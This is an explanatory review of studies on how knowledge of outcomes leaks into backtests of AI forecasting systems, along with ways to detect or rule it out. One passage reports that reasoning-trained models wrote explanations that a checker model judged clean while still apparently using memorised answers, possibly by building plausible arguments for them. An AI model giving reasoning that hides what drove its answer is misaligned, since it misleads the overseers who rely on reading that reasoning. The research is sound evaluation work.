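*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models ignore what they know when told to. The researchers gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions became known before the models' earliest knowledge cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers in training. The outcomes of up to 276 others became known after the latest cutoff, so no model could have learned them. The researchers ran each question three times and averaged the forecasts, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023.

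The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. On average, the models still scored about 0.07 better on the questions whose answers could have been in their training data. If the instruction had worked perfectly, they would have done about equally well on both sets.

Human forecasters did about equally well on the earlier and later questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the models did worse on the later set. In the first two weeks after each question opened, Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24.

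Questions from the last three months of 2024 provide a natural experiment. They came after the training cutoff of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, but the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, ran to about the end of that year.

| Model | Brier score, late-2024 questions | Brier score, questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (could have learned the late-2024 answers) | 0.136 | 0.23 |
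| GPT-5.1 (could not have learned them) | 0.204 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions whose answers neither model could have learned, but DeepSeek was far ahead on questions whose answers only it could have learned. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Question difficulty is unlikely to explain these jumps, because they occurred at different dates for the two models.

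The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. Economics and finance, a separate category, fell in between. Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars receive so much coverage that their outcomes are deeply embedded in a model, while a company's quarterly figures are not. That seems plausible, but each of the six subjects had only about 80 questions, so the percentages are rough.

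This difference between subjects could easily mislead the developer of the invented system. Suppose that the system has almost no forecasting skill and would score 0.24 on both business and political questions without access to the answers. The developer backtests it on past events and instructs it to ignore anything after the forecast date. With leaks of the size that Li and colleagues found, it would score 0.23 on business and about 0.13 on politics. Its skill scores against a constant forecast of 50% would be 8% and 48%. The system would seem much better at forecasting politics, a subject outside its economic training, only because the instruction suppressed fewer of the political answers.

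Leaked answers might also contaminate the economic half of such a backtest. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found the instruction useless for GDP growth, perhaps because newspapers report national statistics almost as heavily as elections.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the leak. Li and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and used another model to check it for references to later events. With the instruction in place, the checker found at least 98% of the explanations free of such references, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgements on a sample of 36, but the gap in scores remained. The gap was larger for the three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), even though the three produced slightly cleaner explanations. Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly,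 that this training rewards a model both for following instructions and for being right, and that the model can do both by building a plausible argument for an answer it has memorised.

Some leaks are obvious from a model's answer. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited parliamentary votes in Turkey and Hungary that took place after the cutoff date in its instructions. In other cases, it is impossible to tell from the text whether the outcome leaked. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024 at 4%, on the grounds that wars seldom end so quickly. It could have reached that forecast either by recalling the outcome or by using base rates sensibly.

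### Revised economic data

A developer can accidentally give a numerical model information from the future through its data, even though the model can't memorise news articles. Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes for years, and a developer who downloads the latest version may not notice that it differs from what was available at the time of the forecast. For example, US third-quarter growth was revised from 3.4% to 4.3% after the midterms.

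Companies revise their figures too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In 2002 it drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest set in 2000 that used the revised figures would give the forecaster early warning of the fraud.

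A language model can mix old and new figures even if nobody downloads the wrong series. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published estimate of GDP growth in each quarter. They modelled its answers as a weighted average and found a weight of about two-thirds on the first estimates and one-third on the revised figures. A model that mixed the figures for the third quarter of 2026 in the same way would recall growth of 3.7%, which appears in neither release.

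A real forecaster also has to wait for each figure to come out. The model's dates for past releases were often a few days off, so on a typical day in the past it would probably have treated at least one major statistic as already out when it wasn't.

Crane and colleagues also looked for signs that the next quarter's growth influenced the model's estimate of the current quarter, even when the prompt ruled out later data. The model's errors were related to how much the next quarter's growth surprised professional forecasters, but only after the researchers controlled for expected, current and earlier growth, so they treat the result as preliminary.

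Revised data are probably a minor problem for the political questions. In Fair's equation, the revision to growth in 2026 would have moved the predicted vote by one point at most. But revisions could make the system's economic forecasts look better than they were, and a developer might then wrongly attribute its success at predicting politics to its skill in economics.

### Search results updated after the forecast date

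Many forecasting systems look up information on the web. In a backtest, the developer usually sets the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 393 Metaculus questions with Google and 389 with DuckDuckGo. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for information from after that date.

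| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

On 134 pages that two people also graded, the model gave the same grade 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Pages leaked answers in several ways. A question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2017 list of missile tests that its editors had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that didn't reveal the answer itself but appeared next to a box of related stories with news of a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO, one page had a last-updated date of 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also reveal an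 answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a detailed timeline of the conflict up to 2025 with no war in it.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. The forecasting model's knowledge cutoff was earlier, so it probably hadn't learned the answers in training. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with only clean ones, so the clean pages hardly helped. With only pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer, its score improved to 0.108.

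These figures allow a rough estimate for a whole backtest. If leaky pages improved the score to 0.108 on 41% of the questions, and it stayed at 0.242 on the rest, the average would be 0.187. The invented system would score almost the same if it got 15 of its 20 questions right and gave each answer a probability of 75%. The real effect of leaks could be smaller, because a real search would also return dozens of clean pages, which might dilute the effect of the leaky ones. It could also be larger, because the search would return strong hints on many of the questions that this calculation treats as clean.

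The problem persists with newer models. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested three models on 827 questions whose outcomes came after all three models' cutoffs. They split each model's explanation into separate claims and estimated how much each claim moved the forecast. Claims that relied on later information accounted for 17% to 19% of the total influence when the models used date-filtered search, and less than 1% when they had no search.

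Search engines can leak information even when every page really is old, because the ranking reflects what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", a city of millions, with results limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the invented case, a search for a finance minister's name might rank an obscure article about a property deal first because the deal later ended the minister's career.

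A search may also return other people's forecasts. In May 2023, users of the betting site Manifold began discussing whether an AI system would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds such a page can copy the crowd's probability. The page doesn't reveal the outcome, but any comparison between the model and the crowd becomes circular.

### Questions that give away their answers

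A backtest question gives away its answer if only one answer could be known by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest run in 2025 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could only have an answer in 2025 if she had died. Likewise, if a tester in 2026 can already score the question "Will the coalition collapse before 2030?", the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way.

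Questions written from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. The dataset includes altered versions of questions with the opposite outcome, meant to balance it, but even weak classifiers could still answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

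If someone based the 20 political questions on last year's headlines, a system could get 15 right by answering yes whenever the wording was oddly specific. It would also easily beat the no-change rule, since headlines mostly report change. A developer who used that rule as the baseline would mistake the system's higher score for political skill.

The choice of questions can also leak information through what it leaves out. When a company closes, journalists stop writing about it, so a tester working from later news is unlikely to ask about its revenue. The remaining questions are mostly about companies that survived, so optimistic forecasts look better than they should. The same could happen with small political parties that dissolve between elections.

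### Preprocessing that mixes training and test data

Before training a model, developers clean the data and fill in missing values. Suppose a government's approval rating is 42% in January and 30% in March, with no poll in February. The developer fills the gap with the average of the two, 36%. If the model uses January and February to forecast March, half of the fall is already in its inputs.

Leakage misled researchers who were trying to predict civil wars. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined 12 studies in this field whose code and data were available. They found leakage in four, all published in leading political science journals. These were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the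 complex models' advantage almost disappeared.

The appendix to an earlier version, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), shows how the leak worked in a study by David Muchlinski and colleagues. Their complex model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The random forest scored 0.94, ahead of three versions of logistic regression.

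More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The researchers filled the gaps using a program that had access to the outcomes, including those in the test data. The filled-in values therefore followed different patterns for war and peace. A random forest can pick out a narrow range of values that goes with peace. Logistic regression can only treat the risk as rising or falling steadily with each variable, so it benefited less from the leak. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps without using the test outcomes, the forest's score fell to 0.64, and the best regression scored 0.68.

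They also reproduced the effect with artificial data. The more values they deleted and filled in by the faulty method, the more accurate the forest appeared, although losing data should make prediction harder.

Two of the other studies reused the data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in, so they had the same problem. The fourth included predictors that already contained the answer, such as the number of civil wars in progress. Without them, none of its models did better than assuming that each country would stay at war or at peace as in the year before, which was right 97.5% of the time.

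None of these errors was visible in the published articles, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them only by going through the code and data. If the invented system's developer reports 15 correct answers but releases neither code nor data, outsiders cannot check for this kind of leak.

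## How can leakage be detected or ruled out?

An outsider who can't see a developer's code or data can still learn a good deal about leakage by querying the system. The simplest tests only require sending it prompts and comparing the answers. Others need the probabilities behind each answer, or a second model whose training stopped earlier. The most reliable test is to have the system forecast events that haven't happened yet, then compare its forecasts with the outcomes.

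### Changing only the date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) starts from the idea that if a model forecasts only from the figures in its prompt, its forecast should be the same whether those figures carry a past date or a future one.

One prompt sets the date at 15 May 2005. It gives the US Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), growth over the past year (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and instructs the model to forecast the interest rate one year later, using no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from these figures. A second prompt keeps the figures and the instruction but changes the date to 15 February 2030, so the model has to forecast the rate for February 2031. No model's training data includes text written in 2030 or later, so the model can't be recalling the actual rate.

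In one answer to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, forecast a rate of 5.0%, exactly the rate a year later. Its explanation relied on how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. The comparison is necessary because a single answer can't show whether the model also remembered the number.

Eliseev and Seleznev therefore collected 100 answers to each prompt. They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, for interest rates, inflation and growth, using three Chinese models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each date, they measured how far apart the two sets of 100 forecasts were. They then mixed the sets, split them at random 10,000 times, and counted how often a random split produced a difference at least as large. No model passed for any of the three series, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates.

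A failure doesn't prove that outcomes leaked. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they put more emphasis on inflation risk, and all their forecasts were higher. In its answers for the real date, Kimi-K2 often mentioned the rate cuts and financial stress of the preceding months, so it clearly wasn't following the instruction to use nothing from after November 2005. But a real forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the rate cuts too.

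A model usually has far more background knowledge like this for a date inside its training data than for today, so a backtest can exaggerate how well the model would do in live use even if no outcome leaks. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. All three models also failed a second version of their test, which allows knowledge up to the forecast date itself. Context bias, leaked outcomes or both could explain that failure. Occasionally an answer makes leakage obvious. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

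A model could also fail because it reacts to the date itself. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the knowledge limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the stated date up to 2035. The forecasts changed, but in most cases much less than they had between the real dates and 2030. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt, but large differences remained when the researchers compared each real date with the same month of 2030.

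Passing the test wouldn't rule out leakage either. A model might recognise the period from its growth, inflation and interest rate, recall what followed, and give the same contaminated forecast under both dates.

For the invented system, a tester could describe a government with 6% inflation and an election in six months, date the description 2023 and then 2035, and compare the predicted probabilities of defeat. If they differ widely, the 2023 forecast reflects something beyond the description. This test is hard to apply to most political questions because they name a person or a party, which indicates the period whatever date the prompt states.

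### Relating accuracy to recall

If memory helps a model forecast, its forecasts should be most accurate where it remembers most. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* bases a statistical test on this prediction. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model whose training data end in December 2023, to predict share prices from news headlines.

To measure recall, they first gave the model only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The probability it assigned to "up" and "down" together is its lookahead propensity, or LAP. A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it abstains. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any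 news.

The researchers then fitted this equation:

Yₜ₊₁ = β₁ μ̂ₜ + β₂ LAPₜ + β₃ (LAPₜ × μ̂ₜ) + εₜ₊₁

- Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome, here the share's return on the next trading day.
- μ̂ₜ is the model's forecast from the headline: +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad.
- LAPₜ is the model's recall of that outcome, measured as above.
- β₁ is the strength of the link between forecast and outcome when recall is zero.
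- β₂ is the link between recall and the outcome when the forecast is neutral.
- β₃ is the extra strength that the forecast gains as recall rises from 0 to 1.
- εₜ₊₁ is the part of the outcome that the equation leaves unexplained.

If memory isn't improving the forecasts, β₃ should be zero. On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, β₁ was 0.141 and β₃ was 0.162, with a standard error of about 0.04. A step from neutral to good news went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher where the model recalled nothing, and 0.303 points higher where recall was complete. A second application, predicting companies' investment from their earnings calls, gave a smaller effect that only just reached statistical significance.

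The test could give a positive β₃ without any leak. Recall was highest in 2020, when share prices swung wildly, and the model's recall is best for dramatic days. A good headline may also move prices more on such days. Stronger evidence of leakage is that the model's up-or-down answers also predicted returns when it was given only the question and no headline, which can only come from training. They did so only in the half of the sample where recall was higher.

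β₃ was no longer significant for headlines from 2024, after the knowledge cutoff. This adds little, because recall was close to zero for every company and so varied too little to estimate β₃ reliably. More usefully, the headline forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, so the model had some skill that didn't depend on memory.

The test shows whether memory contributes to the forecasts but not how much. It needs thousands of cases, so it would not work on the invented system's 20 questions. Given a large set of past political questions, a tester could set Y to 1 if the government fell and 0 if it survived, use the system's probability as the forecast, and measure recall by asking the question without the economic data. But a model that has learned how rarely governments fall may confidently answer "it survived" without remembering anything about the case.

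### Comparing with models that can't know the answer

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) addresses this problem by asking the same questions of models that can't have seen the answers. Each question asked whether the first official estimate of US growth in a given quarter was above or below an annual rate of 2%, and the prompt gave no information except the quarter. The questions covered all 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

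They scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure from the civil war studies on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Here, each pair contains one quarter with growth above 2% and one with growth below it, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the model leans more towards "above" for the stronger quarter. Three strong quarters and two weak ones make six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83.

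For comparison, the researchers used ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained on text up to the end of a particular year. When they matched every quarter with a version trained only on earlier text, the AUC was 0.48. But a single version trained on text up to 2011 scored 0.64 on all 100 outcomes, and still scored 0.59 on the 53 that came after its training text ended.

A model can reach an AUC of 0.64 without having memorised any outcomes, because strong and weak quarters come in runs. If it gives "above" a higher probability for certain years or words, and those happen to coincide with a run of strong quarters, it ranks many pairs of quarters correctly. This score is therefore not evidence of memorisation, and 0.5 is the wrong baseline.

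Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did significantly better than the matched ChronoGPT versions, so they have probably memorised which years were strong. The seven models also scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than ChronoGPT's 2024 version, which could also have learned nearly all the outcomes. None of these gaps was significant after correction for seven comparisons, so it is less clear that the modern models memorised more than that version did.

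The researchers also asked models whether the Federal Reserve raised or lowered its interest rate on a given date. Models from another family, DatedGPT, scored 0.79 on the 31 rate changes they covered, though the outcomes couldn't have been in their training data. The researchers couldn't explain this score and drew no conclusions from the question. Without the comparison, they might have taken 0.79 as strong evidence that a model had memorised the outcomes.

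In the invented case, a tester could give the 20 political questions without any economic data to both the system and a model whose training ended before the events. If the older model gets 12 right from the wording alone, the system's 15 looks much less impressive. If the older model gets 10 right and the system gets 15 without the economic data, leakage is a serious possibility, though the system could also be better at using base rates.

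### Two checks that proved too weak

A seemingly simpler test is to compare the accuracy of a model whose training data could have included the outcomes with that of a model whose training data could not. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried this. They gave each model the Federal Reserve's published statements and minutes, then fed its output into a statistical model that estimates growth in the current quarter before the official figure comes out.

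Models that could have seen the outcomes had typical forecast errors between 3.4% lower and 0.9% higher than versions of ChronoGPT that couldn't. But the comparison covered only 50 quarters, so the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. The result also depended heavily on two unusual years. Without 2021, every model that could have seen the outcomes did worse than ChronoGPT, and without 2020, none did worse.

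Arunkumar and colleagues add that their statistical model predicted growth no better than the average of past growth did. Failing to find a leak in these conditions is very weak evidence that there was none. A developer who reports that a backtest "showed no significant effect of leakage" should also report how large an effect the test could have detected.

Another common check tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. One version, called Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of words in a text to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Training on a text should raise these probabilities, so a high average is meant to indicate that the text was in the training data.

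The method has a basic problem with texts from different years, because the Federal Reserve's language has changed over the decades and a document can look familiar just because its style is familiar. The training text of OLMo-2, an openly developed model, is searchable, so Arunkumar and colleagues could check it directly for distinctive 14-word strings from each document. They found matches for 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and for none released from 2023 onwards.

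Measured against these search results, Min-K% at first did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77. But when the researchers compared only documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC fell to 0.54, indistinguishable from guessing. The score had mostly reflected a document's age and whether it was a short statement or a long set of minutes.

The search itself was more informative. The latest document it found was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. If a developer makes the training text searchable, searching for the relevant articles is much better than inferring their presence from probabilities. Even then, a model could have learned an election result from a paraphrase that the search missed.

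### Models trained only on older text

The tests so far look for leakage in a finished model. Another approach is to train a model on nothing written after a given date, so that it can't have memorised later outcomes. Three families of such models are now available to researchers, with a separate version for each year:

| Family | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Cutoff years |
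|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | 70 billion | 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion per version | 2013 to 2024 |
| PIT ("point in time") | 4 billion | 1 trillion | 2013 to 2024 |

*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 separate models from scratch on web pages sorted by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may be much older, but it can't describe anything from 2016. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single model on web text in date order and saved a copy of the model after each year's text.

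Later knowledge is harder to keep out of the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. This fine-tuning uses example questions and answers, most of which were written by people or recent models, and the examples may mention later events in passing. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used a recent OpenAI model to screen the examples for ChronoGPT, and kept only those that the model was fully confident could have been written before 2000. Yan and colleagues had a model write new examples for each year, using only content from that year's web pages and a fixed list of connecting words.

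He and colleagues then checked for leaks by asking each version of ChronoGPT to complete a list of US presidents. The version trained on text up to 2007 gave "George W." as the president taking office in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Together, the versions named 67 of 83 presidents correctly within their training periods and none after them. In a similar test with famous events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, they got 76 of 80 right within their training periods and again none after them. These tests are too coarse to detect a single misdated article about a minor finance minister.

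Restricting the training text reduces accuracy. In head-to-head comparisons of their answers, ChronoGPT's versions won only 13% to 17% of the time against a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. The PIT models are considerably better. Kelly and colleagues report an average of 58.1% on seven standard tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted Google model of the same size. They describe the sacrifice as "very little", which understates it. The PIT model nearly matches Gemma on everyday physical reasoning but is 27 points behind on easy science questions. All these models are also very small by current standards.

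Models with a known cutoff also make it possible to estimate how much a backtest benefits from knowledge of the future. In one study, He and colleagues built share portfolios from models' judgements of news headlines and compared their Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return by how much returns fluctuate. ChronoGPT, using a version with a cutoff before each year tested, achieved 0.95, while a larger unrestricted model achieved 1.76. On this measure, at least 54% of the unrestricted model's performance didn't depend on leaked outcomes. The rest could come from leakage or from the larger model's greater ability.

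Yan and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by comparing versions from the same model family. When versions of DatedGPT from before each year judged that year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in the news signal was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 version judged all the headlines, including old ones, the figure rose to 0.330 points and the Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65. The 2024 version also did slightly better on general tests, so leakage may not explain all of this modest gain.

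Their main estimate, a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points, is much higher. It is based on how much the 2024 version's judgement adds once the earlier version's judgement is taken into account. But a second competent reading of a headline would usually add something even without leakage, so the premium probably overstates it.

The amount of leakage also depends on the task. Yan and colleagues found that the final PIT model did somewhat better on old headlines than earlier versions. Kelly and colleagues used the same family of models to build monthly portfolios from averaged news, and the final model had no clear advantage. Monthly averaging may dilute the effect of anything a model has memorised about one company on one day. Political questions are more like single headlines, since each concerns one well-reported event.

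The developer of the invented system could take a version with a 2022 cutoff, train it only on economic figures published by then, and ask it the 20 questions about 2023. If it got 15 right, memorised outcomes could not be the reason. A score of 10 would be harder to interpret, because a small model might fail where a larger one would succeed without having memorised the outcomes.

### Hiding names and dates

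An easier approach is to keep the same model and remove names, places and dates from the questions. For example, "Will Germany's finance minister resign in 2024?" becomes "Will the finance minister of a large European economy resign within the year?" If the system still does well, it is probably not just recalling a headline.

However, disguises often fail. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, hiding names removes some of the cues that trigger a memory but leaves subtler ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that hiding names did not reliably prevent recall. Political events are particularly easy to recognise. For example, a question about a country voting on whether to leave a union of 28 states can only be about the United Kingdom in 2016. Economic figures can also reveal the date, since few months combine 5.5% inflation with 1.8% growth and an interest rate of 2%.

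Hiding names also removes legitimate information, such as whether a coalition has already survived three confidence votes or whether a party usually replaces an unpopular minister before an election. If accuracy falls after the names are removed, the system may have lost access to a leaked answer or to background that any informed person would use.

Accuracy can even improve when names are hidden. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin in which trading on a language model's judgements of news headlines made more money after the researchers hid the company names, even for a period covered by the model's training data. Glasserman and Lin suggest that the model's general knowledge of a company distracts it from the news. Hiding names can thus remove a leak and a distraction at once, and the two effects may cancel out, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out a leak.

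### Filtering search results

Using a date-limited model or disguising the question doesn't help if the system can look up the answer. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtesting method that guards against leakage from both memory and search. It uses only questions whose outcomes came after the model's recorded cutoff, and the search tool returns only pages dated at least a day before the outcome. A second language model then reads each search result and discards any that contains information from after that date. This model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour results that point in a particular direction.

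The researchers tested the filter on four models, using 300 questions about events from March to September 2026. The scores are out of 100, with more weight on harder questions:

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

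Removing the filter raised the scores by 13 to 16 points. That is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main experiment, so a ranking of forecasters could easily reflect how carefully each developer had filtered the search results. Leaks account for only part of the increase, because the filter was strict enough to discard about 60% of the results, including some harmless ones such as schedules of future events.

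Some leaks also got through. In a check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, another model flagged 137, or 1.37%, as containing later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had cleared. The rate per forecast is higher, because a model that used all its searches would get up to 20 results, of which perhaps eight would survive the filter. If the leaks were spread evenly, about one such forecast in ten would include at least one later fact, though often one unrelated to the question.

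A date filter can't prevent leakage if the question's own date is wrong. One question was about a race in Monaco, and its official resolution date was later than the race, so a report of the result appeared on the last permitted day. Ma and colleagues kept the question in their results because removing questions after seeing the models' answers could introduce a different bias.

### A protocol for live forecasts

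Only a live test rules out leaked outcomes completely. For the invented system, it could work as follows:

1. Freeze the system. The developer stops all training and gives a copy of the weights to an independent tester. The developer also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that would change if anyone altered them. A system available only through a company's website is less suitable, because the company could update it without telling anyone.
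2. Fix the questions. Someone outside the project writes several hundred political questions before the system answers any of them. Each has a closing date and an exact rule for deciding the outcome. "Will the coalition survive?" might become "Will the same parties hold all cabinet posts on 31 December 2027?" The tester also fixes the scoring rule and the baselines at this stage.
3. Record the answers. The system answers every question on a set day, with a probability for each. The tester immediately deposits the answers with a third party that records the time. If an outcome was already public by then, the question doesn't count.
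4. Log the inputs. The tester saves every prompt, economic figure and search result exactly as the system received it, along with the settings. Others can then check whether the system saw a betting price or someone else's forecast. The saved figures also preserve the economic data as they stood before later revisions.
5. Score everything. The tester publishes the results for all questions, including those on which the system refused to answer or did badly. Nobody changes the system or drops a question along the way.

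It would be worth comparing the system with two other versions run on the same day: the model before its economic training, and the trained system without access to search. If all three do equally well, neither the economic training nor the search results can explain the success.

A good live result would rule out leakage from memorised outcomes, revised data, updated web pages and questions that give away their answers. It would not show that the system had found the causes of political events, because the system could still be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in familiar data but does not help cause it.

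Suppose finance ministers who appear often in economic reports have tended to resign soon afterwards, because the reports name them mostly when a budget has gone wrong. A system could learn to predict resignations by counting how often ministers are named. It would do well in a live test next year, with no leakage, as long as the reports kept following the same pattern. If the finance ministry then started a weekly bulletin that always mentioned the minister, the system would start predicting the minister's resignation even though the minister's job was safe.

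## Does skill learned in one forecasting domain carry over to another?

AI systems not trained specifically for politics now forecast it about as well as skilled people do. In September 2026 such systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest in which people and programs forecast the same events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the questions covered subjects such as laws on data centres, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. One person built the winning program in under 150 hours, and like its rivals it relies on general-purpose language models.

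The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, so a comparison with professionals is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had been ahead by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

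ForecastBench, another comparison, separates two kinds of question that matter for the invented system. Dataset questions come from series such as economic statistics and share prices, while market questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, one system also ranked above them on market questions. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Still, the earlier success on dataset questions suggests that skill with data series doesn't automatically bring equal skill with one-off events.

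Much of what these systems do well, such as finding documents and working out base rates, helps with almost any question that people have written about. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia and monitored Vatican newsletters for one about the pope's travels.

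A score of 15 out of 20 on political questions is therefore fairly ordinary for a system built on a general language model, and the system's economic training may have contributed nothing. The same score would be much harder to explain in a numerical model trained from scratch, which can't process news text.

Even for language models, success doesn't carry over to every type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. A system can forecast the election and the market well but still misjudge how they are related.

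### What forecasting practice teaches a language model

OpenForecaster, an eight-billion-parameter model that Chandak and colleagues trained on questions about world news, shows what forecasting practice can add. They started with about 248,000 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another discarded bad questions and removed hints to the answers. This left 52,183 questions, about 7% of the candidates. The researchers then added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

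Most of the questions were free-form, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. Its reward had two parts:

- 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- A version of the Brier score on which higher is better: 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model gives it probability q, the average reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by giving an honest probability. The first term, p, is the reward for being right, and it matters most on hard questions. Without it, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for not trying. With it, the same guess earns 0.11. A model trained without this term answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about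 40% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the full reward. Rewarding only right answers produced poor calibration.

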